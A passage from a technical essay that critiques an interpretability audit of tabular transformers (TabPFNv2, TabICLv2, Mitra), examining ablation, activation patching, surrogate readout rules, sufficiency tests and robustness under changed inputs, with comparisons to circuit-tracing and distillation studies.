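To separate these roles, Biloš and colleagues compared two probes at layer 9 after a knockout in layer 0. The accuracy of a *frozen* probe, fitted to the intact network and left unchanged, fell from 0.780 to 0.404. A probe retrained on the damaged activations still recovered the labels to some extent. They infer that some class information survives the knockout, but in a form that the rest of the network can't use.

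The second table is also relevant to the paper's suggestion that the MLPs in layers 9 to 11 supply what the vote misses when there are many classes. Removing these MLPs one at a time lowered the result by 1.5 to 6.3 points. But none of the eleven datasets has ten classes, the number at which the vote does worst, so the suggestion remains untested.

Removing a single attention head has surprisingly little effect. Across ten datasets, removing the most important of the six heads at layer 9 lowered the score by 3.1 points on average, and removing any one of the others lowered it by less than 1. The six losses add up to 4.7 points, compared with 38.6 for flattening the whole layer's attention. The heads can probably compensate for one another, although zeroing a head and flattening its attention are different interventions. The same test hardly distinguishes layer 9 from layer 8, where a vote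 doesn't work. Removing the head that mattered most in each run lowered the score by an average of 3.9 points at layer 9 and 3.1 at layer 8.

Biloš and colleagues used a blunter intervention on Mitra. They switched off the attention between rows in every layer, and accuracy on the balance-scale dataset fell from 0.954 to 0.080. They cite this as confirmation that attention between rows carries the prediction. That is true, but it has to be true of any network of this design, because information about the context labels can reach the query row only through that attention. The result would be the same whether Mitra's prediction came from a vote at layer 9, a comparison of prototypes or something else entirely. The very low accuracy doesn't mean much either. About 8% of the rows in balance-scale belong to its rarest class, so the network probably predicted that class for every query row.

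### TabICLv2: no block matters until all of them do

The same intervention has very different effects on TabICLv2. Flattening the attention in its first block costs 2.3 points on average, and in its last block 0.2 points. No two neighbouring blocks cost more than 3.9 points together. Removing single MLPs costs at most 2.0 points on average, although one dataset lost 30 points when the MLP in block 8 was missing. The losses grow when Biloš and colleagues flatten more blocks at once:

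| Blocks with flattened attention | Mean accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 0.862 |
| First 3 | 0.810 |
| Last 3 | 0.804 |
| First 6 | 0.789 |
| Last 6 | 0.737 |
| All 12 | 0.572 |

Flattening attention in all twelve blocks causes an average loss of 29 points across the datasets. When we flatten one neighbouring pair of blocks at a time, the losses from the six pairs add up to only 10 points. The blocks can evidently compensate for one another, so a researcher who tested them one at a time would wrongly conclude that attention hardly matters in this network. The loss from flattening all twelve was 78 points on MiceProtein, but no more than 5 on a quarter of the datasets.

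Flattening attention in TabICLv2 causes a loss of 29 points, even though attention is already diffuse at every layer. This shows that small departures from uniform attention have a large effect when they add up over twelve blocks.

The flattened network is also much less accurate than a linear probe on the input to these blocks, which reaches 81.2%. The probe has the advantage of being fitted to each table's labels, but the comparison still suggests that flattened blocks may damage information that was present in their input. Something similar happens in the preceding stage, which compresses each row into a vector. When Biloš and colleagues knocked out that stage's last block, TabICLv2's accuracy fell from 0.864 to 0.583, but a probe retrained on the damaged vectors still reached 0.752.

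The version of TabICLv2 that predicts numbers lacks this robustness. Flattening only its first block lowers $R^2$ from 0.805 to 0.029, and removing only its last MLP lowers $R^2$ to −0.63.

### Why patching every site restores everything

*Activation patching* works in the opposite direction. A researcher runs the network once normally and once with some corruption, such as shuffled labels. Then they copy activations from the clean run into the corrupted run at one site and measure how much of the lost accuracy returns:

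$$\text{recovery} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Biloš and colleagues patched TabPFNv2 after layers 0, 5 and 9. Shuffling the labels lowered accuracy from 0.874 to 0.497, and patching after any of the three layers restored it to 0.874, a recovery of 1.00. Recovery was the same when they knocked out part of layer 0 instead of shuffling the labels.

Full recovery was guaranteed because each layer computes its output only from the previous layer's activations. Once all the activations after layer 5 match the clean run, everything from layer 6 onwards must match too. Patching after layer 3 or layer 8 would give the same result, even in a network that doesn't use voting. A recovery of 1.00 confirms that the code works, but it can't single out a layer. Biloš and colleagues explain this in their appendix on predicting numbers, yet elsewhere they write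 that patching "localizes the sites that carry the corruption".

In the one exception, patching the vectors that TabICLv2 uses to summarise each row recovered only 4% of the accuracy lost to shuffled labels (or 9% if calculated from the average accuracies in the same table). Biloš and colleagues relate this to the compression at that stage. A simpler explanation is that TabICLv2 adds the labels after computing these vectors, so the shuffled labels still enter the network after the patch.

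Patching is more informative when it replaces only part of a layer. Gupta, Kumar and colleagues (2026), in *Where Computation Lives Inside TabPFN*, studied the version of TabPFN-2.5 that predicts numbers, using two synthetic tasks. They also found about 100% recovery at every layer when they patched whole layers. They took this as a sign that the information is spread throughout the network, but here too the result follows from patching whole layers.

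They then patched and removed single attention heads. These heads attend between columns, not between rows, so the experiment doesn't test a vote directly, but it does show that the layer with the largest effect can depend on the intervention. On the task $a \cdot b + c$, removing the most important head did the most damage at layer 0, but patching that head restored the most at layer 6. On a task with 50 columns, removing it did the most damage at layer 16. Patching in clean activations from a single late head sometimes moved the output further from the clean prediction, probably because they didn't match the corrupted activations around them.

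Sharp attention doesn't guarantee that a head is important. At layer 0, two heads had about equally sharp attention, but removing one had a large effect and removing the other had almost none. This is a reason for caution about layer 9 in TabPFNv2, which was chosen for its sharp attention.

### The sufficiency test that the audit describes

One of the audit's four criteria for a faithful surrogate is that the rule survives an intervention "that preserves only the components named by the rule", which is a test of sufficiency. An appendix gives two examples. The test for the vote would flatten the attention everywhere except at layer 9, and the test for the prototype rule would replace the final activations with class means.

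The audit's summary table marks this criterion as passed for every rule, but the evidence it lists is of another kind:

| Network | Rule | Evidence listed | What the evidence tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2 | Vote at layer 9 | Flattening layer 9 gives majority-class accuracy | Necessity |
| Mitra | Vote at layer 9 | Switching off attention between rows | Necessity, in all layers at once |
| TabICLv2 | Prototype, final layer | Rules fail on the other network | Fidelity of other rules |
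| TabICLv2 (predicting numbers) | Linear prototype | kNN tracks the predictions | Fidelity of another rule |

The last row is especially odd because the linear prototype rule fails the criteria for correlation and accuracy. It never matched the network, so it can't have continued to match it after an intervention. The audit therefore specifies the right test but gives no result for it.

For the vote, the test in the appendix would need some care. Layer 9 computes its attention weights from the activations below it, so flattening the earlier layers would change the very component that the test is supposed to preserve. One could avoid this by recording the weights at layer 9 in an ordinary run and holding them fixed. The next step would be to replace each context row's value vector with the average for its class, $\bar{v}_c$. In attention head $h$, the layer's output then becomes

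$$\sum_{i=1}^{n} \alpha_i^{(h)}\, \bar{v}_{y_i}^{(h)} = \sum_c \hat{p}_h(c)\, \bar{v}_c^{(h)}$$

where $\hat{p}_h(c)$ is that head's vote for class $c$. The attention step can now pass on nothing about a query row except its votes. Finally, one would replace the query rows' own activations before layer 9 with their average and flatten the attention in layers 10 and 11. If the native head still returned its usual classes, the vote would be sufficient. If it failed only at one of the steps, that step would show which of the vote's omissions matters.

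A more basic problem with the prototype rule is that it averages the final activations of the context rows, while TabICLv2's head reads only those of the query row. Overwriting the context rows' final activations with random numbers would make the rule's prediction meaningless but leave the head's unchanged, so the rule depends on activations that don't cause the network's prediction.

The rule may still describe well where the network places rows in its activation space. TabICLv2's layers seem to move each query row into a region that belongs to its class, near the context rows of that class. The audit's second example would test this by giving the head the nearest class mean in place of the query row's activations and checking whether it returns the same class. The test needs only one extra pass through the two-layer head for each class mean.

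### What the readout transplants test

The evidence listed for the prototype rule comes from applying each network's rule to the other network's activations, which Biloš and colleagues call transplantation. Both transplants fail, as the comparison of labels showed. The vote is only 47.0% accurate on TabICLv2, and the prototype rule is 52.3% accurate on TabPFNv2. They describe this as a "direct causal test" and conclude that each network's layers and readout are "jointly designed".

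A transplant compares outputs, like the tests of agreement, and differs from them only in using a rule that nobody proposed for the network in question. It isn't a causal test, because it leaves both networks unchanged. TabPFNv2 makes the same predictions whether or not a researcher computes class means from its activations.

Transplants are still useful as a control, because if a vote over attention weights were 80% accurate on any network's activations, we would learn little about TabPFNv2 from the vote's success on it. The failures show that the rules are somewhat specific to their networks. They are less specific in Mitra, where kNN trails the vote by only 2.6 points and the prototype rule by 4.6.

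Biloš and colleagues also fitted new linear heads to the final activations. On TabICLv2, the new head scored within one point of the native head on 32 of the 49 datasets. Since kNN and the prototype rule do about as well, TabICLv2's layers do not seem to depend on one particular readout.

On TabPFNv2, the new linear head reached only 61.7%, and adding capacity didn't help. On ten datasets, a linear head had an accuracy of 71.9%, while one with four hidden layers had 58.7%. The new heads probably did poorly because they learned from context rows, as the comparison of layers suggested. If so, their poor results reflect how they were fitted more than how TabPFNv2 reads out its answer.

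### Replacement models in language models

*Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) reports a sufficiency test on an 18-layer language model. The researchers trained a substitute for all the model's MLPs, made of up to 10 million units called features. Only a few features are active at a time, and many respond to something a person can recognise. The *replacement model*, which uses the substitute in place of the MLPs and keeps the original attention layers, chose the same next token as the original model on 50% of prompts. These prompts were fairly hard, because the researchers had excluded those on which the original was wrong or more than 80% confident.

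TabPFNv2's vote agrees with its head on 87.4% of labels, but that doesn't make it a better account than the replacement model. The vote takes over only at layer 9 and uses attention weights from the intact network. The replacement model passes its own outputs from one layer to the next, so early errors can grow. It also predicts one of thousands of possible tokens, while the vote predicts one of at most ten classes.

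To study a single prompt, Ameisen and colleagues add a correction for the substitute model's errors at each layer and hold the attention weights fixed, so its output matches the original model's exactly. They point out that this match doesn't guarantee that the two models use the same mechanism, since the corrections force it on that prompt. The models could respond differently to the same intervention.

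They therefore tested how well the replacement predicts the effects of interventions on the original model. For pairs of features, they compared the first feature's influence on the second in the replacement with the effect of removing the first feature in the original. The rank correlation was 0.72. They also made the same change in both models. One layer later, the resulting changes in activations had a cosine similarity of about 0.8, but the discrepancies grew considerably over later layers. A replacement that matches the original's output perfectly can therefore predict an intervention's effects fairly well one layer later but poorly several layers later.

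Because they hold attention fixed, Ameisen and colleagues also can't explain why the model attends where it does, which on some prompts is the interesting part. A vote with TabPFNv2's own weights has the same limitation, since it doesn't explain why some context rows count and others don't. Biloš and colleagues tried to predict those weights from the distances between rows. Distances between activations at layer 8 explained 48% of the variance, and adding three measures of similarity between the original rows raised this to 60%.

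Comparing the effects of small changes would work well for testing the vote account. Ameisen and colleagues cite Miller and colleagues' finding that scores for such accounts depend heavily on the details of how one removes a component. A small change keeps the activations close to normal, so its results should be less sensitive to those details than the results of flattening a whole layer. One could move 0.05 of the attention at layer 9 from one context row to another and record how the head's scores change. If TabPFNv2 counts labels, moving attention between two rows of the same class should have no effect. Moving it from a row of class A to a row of class B should raise B's score relative to A's by the same amount for any such pair of rows. If the effect depends on the rows' other features, layer 9 is passing on more than a vote.

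## Testing the rule on changed inputs

A surrogate readout and a native head can agree on almost every ordinary test row and still follow different rules. Suppose they disagree on every patient with one rare combination of measurements, and on no others. If these patients make up 2% of the test data, agreement is 98%. In a clinic where they make up 30% of cases, agreement falls to 70%, although neither rule has changed.

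*All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful* (2026) proves a general version of this. Suppose that an explanation and the model it explains have average losses within $\varepsilon_0$ of each other on ordinary data, but that the explanation's loss is higher by $\delta$ in some rare region. If a share

$$\lambda = \frac{\Delta + \varepsilon_0}{\delta}$$

of the inputs now comes from that region, the explanation's average loss exceeds the model's by at least $\Delta$. With $\delta = 0.5$ and $\varepsilon_0 = 0.01$, for example, a gap of 0.1 requires a share of 22%. So a damaging shift exists for any surrogate that is wrong somewhere, but the theorem doesn't tell us how often such shifts happen in practice.

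### Simplified transformers on brackets and code

*Robust and Stable Black Box Explanations* (2020) reported how much fidelity simple explanations of models such as random forests lost on shifted data. In *Interpretability Illusions in the Generalization of Simplified Models* (2023), Friedman, Lampinen and colleagues studied the same problem in simplifications of a transformer's internals.

Friedman and colleagues trained two-layer transformers on sequences of nested brackets, with 20 types of bracket and a maximum depth of 10. To predict a closing bracket, the network has to find the most recent bracket that is still open, which it does with the attention in its second layer. They simplified this attention by projecting the query and key vectors onto a few main directions of variation, replacing each vector with the nearest of a set of cluster centres, or giving all the attention to the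 highest-scoring item. The rest of the network stayed the same.

The original network was always right on familiar bracket structures, nearly always right on new ones, and right about 75% of the time on deeper nesting. The simplified network, which kept only four directions, matched the original's predictions on nearly 100% of familiar structures but much less often on new ones. Someone who studied only the simplified network would underestimate how well the original generalises.

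The version that gave all the attention to one item matched the original on familiar and new structures, but was slightly more accurate than the original on deeper nesting. A surrogate can therefore match the original on one kind of changed input but not on another.

Friedman and colleagues found a similar gap in four-layer models that predict the next character of computer code. They trained the models on Java and simplified one attention head at a time. The simplified models matched the originals more often on Java than on JavaScript, PHP or Go. The worst case was a head that seems to copy words from earlier in the code. Simplifying it left 75% of predictions of repeated words unchanged in Java, but as few as 61% in the other languages. They found no gap on more deeply nested Java, perhaps because human-written code offers other clues to the right bracket. These figures cover only characters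 that the original model predicted correctly, so they don't show whether the simplified models reproduce its mistakes on unfamiliar code.

One possible explanation is that the directions and clusters came from training sequences, which may lack features that matter for harder sequences. Another is that these features were present but varied too little to be among the main directions. Neither explains why the one-item version failed, since it involved no fitting to data. Its failure also means that a vote or a prototype rule won't necessarily carry over to new inputs just because it has no fitted directions.

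### The same ordinary score under different rules

In *Can Interpretation Predict Behavior on Unseen Data?*, Li, Kaufmann and colleagues (2025) trained 270 small transformers to judge whether a string of parentheses is balanced, using training data that could not distinguish between two rules. Every training string either had equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and was properly nested, or failed both conditions. A network could therefore succeed by counting or by checking the nesting, and all 270 reached at least 99% accuracy.

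Both rules are always right on these strings, so each agrees with every network at least 99% of the time. Li and colleagues then tested the networks on 1,000 strings with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets but bad nesting, such as ")(". The two rules disagree on all of these strings. Some networks followed the counting rule, and others followed the nesting rule.

A few one-layer networks did neither, and classified the new strings by their first symbol. This rule is right on only about 75% of ordinary strings, so anyone comparing labels on those strings would have rejected it as an account of these networks, even though it describes what they do on the new ones. Li and colleagues suspect that the rule is left over from early training, and that the networks learned to suppress it only on the kind of data they were trained on.

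Networks with attention heads that tracked nesting on ordinary strings usually applied the nesting rule to the new ones. But when Li and colleagues removed these heads, they found that some had worked against the rule. The effect of removing a head on ordinary strings also correlated only weakly with the effect on new ones, so ablation results may not carry over to changed inputs either.

Studies of *circuits*, subsets of a network's components that researchers identify as doing a particular task, have run into related problems. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) reports that searches using common or rare words found structurally different circuits that implement the same computation. Choosing the circuit that best matches the full network can also mean choosing one that performs worse on held-out data. In one setting in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026), when the matching score ranked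 a pair of circuits wrongly, following it lowered held-out performance by an average of 11.75 percentage points. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a November review, describes the fidelity of simplified stand-ins for a network as still an open problem.

On changed inputs, a surrogate's agreement with the network needs to be measured separately from its accuracy. In an experiment on California house prices, *Faithful to What?* fits a network and a linear surrogate to the middle 80% of the income range. The surrogate's $R^2$ against the network's predictions was about 0.65 in that range and fell to 0.289 in the lowest tenth of incomes. The paper attributes the fall to the network's non-linear behaviour there, but some of it may reflect a narrower spread of predictions, since $R^2$ divides the squared error by the variance of the network's predictions. In the highest tenth, $R^2$ was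 again about 0.65, but the surrogate predicted prices better than the network did, although it had done clearly worse in the middle range.

### Distilled students on unfamiliar data

Distilled students often disagree with their teachers even on ordinary test images (see the comparison of labels). Stanton and colleagues also found that training on more heavily altered images lowered agreement on the images used for distillation but could raise it on test images. High agreement on the data used for fitting is therefore a poor predictor of agreement even on ordinary test data.

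There is less evidence about agreement on data from a different source. *ShiftKD* (2023) tests distillation under distribution shift, but it measures the student's performance rather than its agreement with the teacher. Its stated aim is to produce a student that is robust even when the teacher is not, and such a student must disagree with the teacher where the teacher fails.

*Faithful Knowledge Distillation* (2023) gives examples of images that the student and teacher label the same way until a small perturbation makes their labels differ, and proposes counting such images in a test set. In other examples, the labels still match after the perturbation but the two models' confidence differs greatly, so the probabilities need checking too.

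### The audit's perturbations

Biloš and colleagues altered tables in eight ways and measured how much accuracy each network lost. They expected two of the changes to hurt the proposed readouts specifically. One flips the labels of the most central 15% of context rows, which should corrupt a vote. The other replaces each value with its rank in the column, which should erase the distances that prototypes depend on. They expected four other changes to hurt any flexible classifier, and two smooth rescalings to do little harm. As a control, they trained an MLP from scratch on each altered table.

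The table gives the change in accuracy in percentage points on 24 datasets, with 95% confidence intervals. The Mitra figures are for version 1.1.

| Change to the table | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 | Mitra | Refitted MLP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels of central rows flipped | −3.7 (−5.5 to −2.1) | −3.3 (−4.8 to −1.9) | −2.8 (−4.0 to −1.6) | −2.8 (−4.0 to −1.6) |
| Values replaced by ranks | −8.0 (−15.1 to −2.4) | −10.1 (−18.7 to −3.4) | −0.4 (−1.0 to +0.1) | −4.3 (−8.4 to −1.1) |
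| Main directions shrunk, minor ones enlarged | −8.3 (−13.7 to −3.6) | −5.0 (−8.7 to −2.0) | −8.9 (−14.7 to −4.0) | −10.2 (−17.6 to −4.7) |
| Noisy rows added | −1.5 (−2.4 to −0.7) | −0.6 (−1.5 to +0.5) | −0.5 (−1.3 to +0.2) | −2.7 (−3.9 to −1.7) |
| Labels near class boundaries flipped | −1.7 (−2.5 to −1.0) | −1.2 (−2.2 to −0.1) | −1.5 (−3.3 to +0.4) | −2.9 (−4.2 to −1.7) |
| Mislabelled rows added at class centres | −0.2 (−0.9 to +0.6) | −0.3 (−1.2 to +0.5) | −0.3 (−0.9 to +0.4) | −0.7 (−1.5 to +0.2) |
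| Soft-exponential rescaling | −2.2 (−3.7 to −0.8) | −2.3 (−3.9 to −0.8) | −2.5 (−3.8 to −1.2) | −4.1 (−5.9 to −2.3) |
| Cube-root rescaling | −1.1 (−2.5 to +0.1) | −0.3 (−1.4 to +1.2) | −0.3 (−0.8 to 0.0) | −4.8 (−8.7 to −1.7) |

Biloš and colleagues conclude that the first two changes hurt TabPFNv2 and TabICLv2 substantially more than the MLP, and that this isolates the readouts as the source of the extra loss. But with flipped labels, TabPFNv2 lost only 0.9 points more than the MLP and TabICLv2 only 0.5 more, and both networks' confidence intervals include the MLP's average loss of 2.8 points. The test they cite compares each network's losses across the different changes, so it doesn't show that either network lost more than the MLP.

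The choice of control also matters. XGBoost, refitted on the same altered tables, lost 4.8 points from flipped labels, more than any of the three networks. XGBoost combines decision trees and doesn't compare the query with individual context rows, so it has neither a vote of this kind nor prototypes. On all 49 datasets, XGBoost lost 4.6 points from flipped labels, while TabPFNv2 lost only 2.6. With XGBoost as the control, TabPFNv2 would seem unusually robust to this change.

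Flipped labels also don't separate the proposed rules from each other. They corrupt votes, but they move class means as well, and they mislead any method that learns from labels. The three networks lost similar amounts, and Mitra, which supposedly votes, lost less than TabICLv2, which supposedly doesn't. (Mitra's loss and interval are identical to the MLP's, which could be a coincidence or a copying error.)

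Suppose there are two classes, and a rule with 85% accuracy copies the label of one context row for each query. If the flipped rows supply 15% of the copied labels, and the rule's original errors are spread evenly, its accuracy falls to $0.85^2 + 0.15^2 = 0.745$, a loss of 10.5 points, whereas TabPFNv2 lost 3.7 points. TabPFNv2's attention may be spread over enough rows to outvote the flipped labels, or it may shift away from rows whose labels look wrong. Computing the vote on the altered tables would help distinguish these explanations.

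Converting values to ranks probably did more than erase the distances between them. A decision tree only compares values with cut-offs, so it should lose almost nothing if a transformation keeps the values in order and treats context and query rows alike. XGBoost, which uses decision trees, lost 0.0 points from the cube-root rescaling, as expected, but it lost 7.6 from the ranks, nearly as much as TabPFNv2. If the code ranked context and query rows separately, for example, the same measurement could get a different value in each group.

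Biloš and colleagues attribute Mitra's loss of only 0.4 points to its preprocessing, which converts values to quantiles. That would protect it from a change of scale but probably not from mismatched ranks, so the test may have been slightly different for Mitra. If they are right, Mitra's robustness to ranks would come from its preprocessing rather than its readout.

### Scoring the surrogate on the altered tables

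These figures all measure the networks' accuracy. Biloš and colleagues did not report how often the surrogates agreed with the networks on the altered tables, so we don't know whether the vote fails on the same rows as TabPFNv2, or the prototype rule on the same rows as TabICLv2. Correctly predicting a fall in accuracy is weak evidence for a rule when many other rules predict the same fall.

A sharper test would recompute each surrogate on the altered table, with its layer and settings fixed in advance, and look at the individual predictions that changed. Let $\hat{y}_j$ and $\hat{y}'_j$ be the head's predictions for query row $j$ before and after the change, and $\hat{s}_j$ and $\hat{s}'_j$ the surrogate's. Among rows where the two agreed beforehand and the head then changed its prediction, the share of changes that the surrogate follows is

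$$F = \frac{\#\{j : \hat{s}_j = \hat{y}_j,\; \hat{y}'_j \neq \hat{y}_j,\; \hat{s}'_j = \hat{y}'_j\}}{\#\{j : \hat{s}_j = \hat{y}_j,\; \hat{y}'_j \neq \hat{y}_j\}}$$

A surrogate can fail completely on this measure even when its overall agreement is high. Suppose a surrogate agrees with the head on 900 of 1,000 rows, and the alteration changes the head's prediction on 40 of those 900. A surrogate that never changes its predictions still agrees on the other 860, so agreement falls by at most 4 percentage points, but $F$ is zero. One should also count the rows where the surrogate's prediction changes and the head's does not, because a surrogate that changes its predictions too often could otherwise score well.

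The most informative changes are those for which rival rules predict different classes, like the badly nested strings that Li and colleagues used. For example, adding correctly labelled but distant rows to a class might move the class mean without changing the query's nearest neighbours. New context rows can change every activation in these networks, so one would have to recompute all the rules and keep the cases where they disagree. The head's choices on those cases would be evidence for one rule over another. kNN on the raw columns and another network's head would again serve as reference points.

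One of the audit's additional experiments comes close to this. Biloš and colleagues moved context rows only in directions that a ridge regression (a simple linear method) ignores. The regression's predictions stayed the same, but TabPFNv2 lost 4.7 points. This counts against the regression as an account of TabPFNv2, because the network responds to changes that don't affect the regression. The same design could test the vote by looking for changes that alter the head's prediction but not the vote.

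### More context rows

The audit measures surrogate agreement under one mild change, the number of context rows. For six of the larger datasets, Biloš and colleagues measured it with both 1,000 rows and 1,500 rows (1,399 for red_wine), using five random seeds.

Averaged over the six datasets, the vote's agreement with TabPFNv2 rose from 0.837 to 0.851, and the prototype rule's agreement with TabICLv2 rose from 0.923 to 0.924. The audit gives 0.860 for the vote with the larger context, but its individual figures average to that only if red_wine is left out. The largest change was on mfeat-morphological, where the vote's agreement rose from 0.753 to 0.816, but this could be due to chance, given five seeds and twelve comparisons.

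The check supports only the conclusion that adding 50% more context rows from the same table makes little difference on average. Because the extra rows come from the same source, the check does not test agreement under distribution shift. A table of 1,500 rows is also still small.

Differences between datasets remain much larger. With 1,500 context rows, the vote's agreement ranges from 0.745 on steel-plates-fault to 0.986 on Is-this-a-good-customer, almost as wide a range as with 1,000 rows (0.728 to 0.996). So someone applying the vote to a new table can't assume it will agree with TabPFNv2 about 85% of the time.

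Steel-plates-fault, the dataset with the lowest value, probably has seven classes rather than the two listed in the audit's inventory. The audit's identifier for it belongs to OpenML's *Steel Plates Faults Data Set* (2017), whose classes are seven types of fault. The audit also refers to a seven-class task in a group of datasets where only steel-plates-fault could fit, and it counts 24 two-class datasets although its inventory lists 25. If the dataset does have seven classes, its low agreement fits the general trend, since the vote generally tracks TabPFNv2 better when there are few classes.

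## Combining the measures into one verdict

Each measure so far misses something that another can catch, so it makes sense to require several at once. Biloš and colleagues do this with a four-part test. They call a surrogate faithful if it meets all of these conditions:

- Its probabilities correlate with the native head's at $r \ge 0.85$, averaged over the 49 datasets. This should exclude rules that pick the right class but misjudge how likely the classes are.
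- Its accuracy gap, averaged over the same datasets, is at most 3 pp. This should exclude rules that resemble the head overall but do worse on hard rows.
- Its labels agree with the head's at a Cohen's kappa of at least 0.8, computed for each dataset and then averaged. This should exclude rules that reach the head's accuracy by being right on different rows.
- It still matches the network after an intervention that preserves only the components it names. This should exclude rules that depend on machinery they leave out.

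None of these conditions tests calibration, so the prototype rule can pass with eleven times TabICLv2's calibration error.

### The verdicts

An appendix to the audit gives these verdicts:

| Network | Rule | r ≥ 0.85 | Gap ≤ 3 pp | Kappa ≥ 0.8 | Intervention |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabPFNv2, up to eight classes | Vote, layer 9 | Pass (0.93) | Pass (2 pp) | Pass | Pass |
| TabPFNv2, ten classes | Vote, layer 9 | Fail (0.71–0.76) | Borderline | Borderline | Pass |
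| TabPFNv2, predicting numbers | Vote | Pass | Pass | Not applicable | Pass |
| TabICL, three releases | Prototype, final layer | Pass | Pass (1 pp) | Pass | Pass |
| TabICLv2, predicting numbers | Linear prototype | Fail | Fail | Not applicable | Pass |
| Mitra | Vote, layer 9 | Pass (0.89) | Borderline (4.5 pp) | Pass | Pass |

Several of the passes are not supported by a published figure, including every pass for kappa and the prototype rule's pass for correlation. The passes for intervention are based on other kinds of experiment.

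The published figures contradict the pass for the version of TabPFNv2 that predicts numbers. The vote's correlation with its predictions averages 0.745 over ten datasets. The shortfall comes from one dataset, forest_fires, where $r$ is −0.577 and TabPFNv2 itself does slightly worse than always predicting the average. Without that dataset, the mean correlation is 0.89. Leaving it out is defensible, but the paper should disclose the omission. The paper also doesn't explain what a gap of 3 percentage points means for a model that has no classes.

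The 1 pp gap for TabICL applies only to version 2. The two earlier releases have gaps of 2.2 and 2.4 pp, which still pass, but by a much smaller margin.

### Two gaps, two standards

Averaged over all 49 datasets, the vote is 5.0 pp less accurate than TabPFNv2, so it fails by Biloš and colleagues' definition. They do say that Mitra's vote fails, with a gap of 4.5 pp. No cut-off on the mean gap could pass TabPFNv2's vote and fail Mitra's, because TabPFNv2's gap is larger.

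The verdicts differ because the authors divide TabPFNv2's datasets by number of classes and judge Mitra on all of its datasets together. Dividing them is reasonable, since the vote does track TabPFNv2 less well when there are many classes. But if the gap averages 2 pp on the 41 datasets with up to eight classes, then on the eight datasets with ten classes it must average

$$\frac{49 \times 5.0 - 41 \times 2}{8} \approx 20 \text{ pp}$$

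The paper marks this as borderline, as it does Mitra's 4.5 pp, but another of its tables lists the vote as Mitra's faithful surrogate without qualification.

### Counting datasets instead of averaging

Biloš and colleagues also report that TabPFNv2's vote meets the joint criterion on 40 of 49 datasets, and TabICLv2's prototype rule on 43. To show that little depends on the exact cut-offs, they recount with stricter and looser ones:

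| Correlation cut-off | Vote: gap ≤ 5 pp | Vote: ≤ 3 pp | Vote: ≤ 1 pp | Prototype: ≤ 5 pp | Prototype: ≤ 3 pp | Prototype: ≤ 1 pp |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r ≥ 0.80 | 43 | 42 | 38 | 46 | 45 | 41 |
| r ≥ 0.85 | 41 | 40 | 36 | 44 | 43 | 40 |
| r ≥ 0.90 | 37 | 36 | 32 | 41 | 41 | 38 |

The counts are fairly stable, but they use only the correlation and the gap, and adding kappa would lower them. Kappa can't exceed raw agreement, and the vote agrees with TabPFNv2 on less than 80% of labels in three of the six larger datasets, so kappa is below 0.8 in all three. In a fourth, red_wine, agreement is 80.3%, so kappa could reach 0.8 only if chance agreement were below 2%, which isn't realistic with six classes. Another six datasets have published correlations below 0.85. With these ten failures, at most 39 datasets can pass. The true number may be much lower, because two-class datasets need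 agreement of about 90% or more to reach a kappa of 0.8.

Counting also changes the question. The definition concerns a mean over datasets, and a rule can pass on most datasets while its mean fails. If 40 datasets have a gap of at most 3 pp and the mean over all 49 is 5.0 pp, the other nine must average at least

$$\frac{49 \times 5.0 - 40 \times 3}{9} = 13.9 \text{ pp}$$

In the top row of the table, the gap is at most 1 pp on 38 datasets, at most 3 pp on four more, and at most 5 pp on another. These 43 datasets contribute at most 55 points to the total of 245, so the remaining six have an average gap of at least 31.7 pp. The vote is therefore about as accurate as TabPFNv2 on most datasets but much less accurate on a few, and the mean gap of 5.0 pp is not typical of either group.

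There is some reason to doubt these figures. One of the six must be analcatdata_dmft, where $r$ is only 0.495. TabPFNv2's accuracy on that dataset is 21.6%, so the gap there can be at most 21.6 pp, and the other five must average about 34 pp. None of the six datasets with published agreement could have a gap that large. The vote may fail on a few datasets, but the correlations come from a run with 20 random seeds and the mean gap from a run with five, and the counts may not match either. Publishing the 49 individual gaps would settle this and show whether the same pattern underlies Mitra's 4.5 pp.

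The 3 pp cut-off also needs justification. TabPFNv2 is 2.6 pp more accurate than a tuned XGBoost on this benchmark, so a rule could lose that entire lead and still pass. Some surrogates in *Faithful to What?* matched their network closely but still lost its lead.

### The authors' defence

Biloš and colleagues anticipate the objection that matching outputs do not reveal a mechanism. They offer their rules only as "simple, falsifiable descriptions" of input-output behaviour. On this view, TabPFNv2 merely acts as if it took a weighted vote. They consider the rules useful because they predict which changes to the data will hurt a network, show that each network's layers suit its own readout, and identify the components that matter for pruning and debugging.

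There is good precedent for using "faithful" in this behavioural sense. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of ways to evaluate explanations, lists "output faithfulness" as a common metric, with 34 references. This metric compares a surrogate's outputs with those of the original model. If the outputs are labels, TabICLv2's prototype rule can fairly be called faithful.

The defence is harder to reconcile with the rest of the audit. According to the abstract, causal interventions confirm each readout. The benefit for pruning also depends on a claim about internals, because if the vote doesn't describe how TabPFNv2 computes its answer, an engineer can't use it to decide which layers to keep. The evidence that layer 9 matters comes from flattening its attention, an experiment that would have been just as informative without the vote.

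I think a falsifiable description should also lose its label when it misses its cut-off. The paper discloses the 5.0 pp gap and, in a summary table, describes the vote as a "descriptive surrogate only", which seems about right. If so, the passes in the other table are too strong a claim.

The intervention matters so much because a rule with the wrong mechanism can easily meet the other conditions. TabPFNv2's head would probably meet them as a surrogate for TabICLv2, since its accuracy gap would be only 1.0 percentage points and it agrees with TabICLv2 on more labels than the prototype rule does. Yet the paper's main finding is that these two networks work differently.

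*Surrogate Fidelity* (2026), which asks when open language models can stand in for closed ones, recommends validating a surrogate at the level of analysis it will be used for. It found that neither matching predictions nor matching mechanisms guaranteed matching attributions, which are estimates of which parts of the input mattered. Comparing outputs is therefore enough for someone who only wants to predict TabPFNv2's labels, but not for someone who wants to remove layers.

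### Why the measures disagree

In *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026) give reasons to doubt that a better formula could combine the measures into one score. They study explanations of single predictions, such as a list of the words that mattered most. One standard score measures whether the prediction stays the same when only those words are kept, and another measures whether it changes when they are deleted. They prove that these two scores can rank the same pair of explanations in opposite orders.

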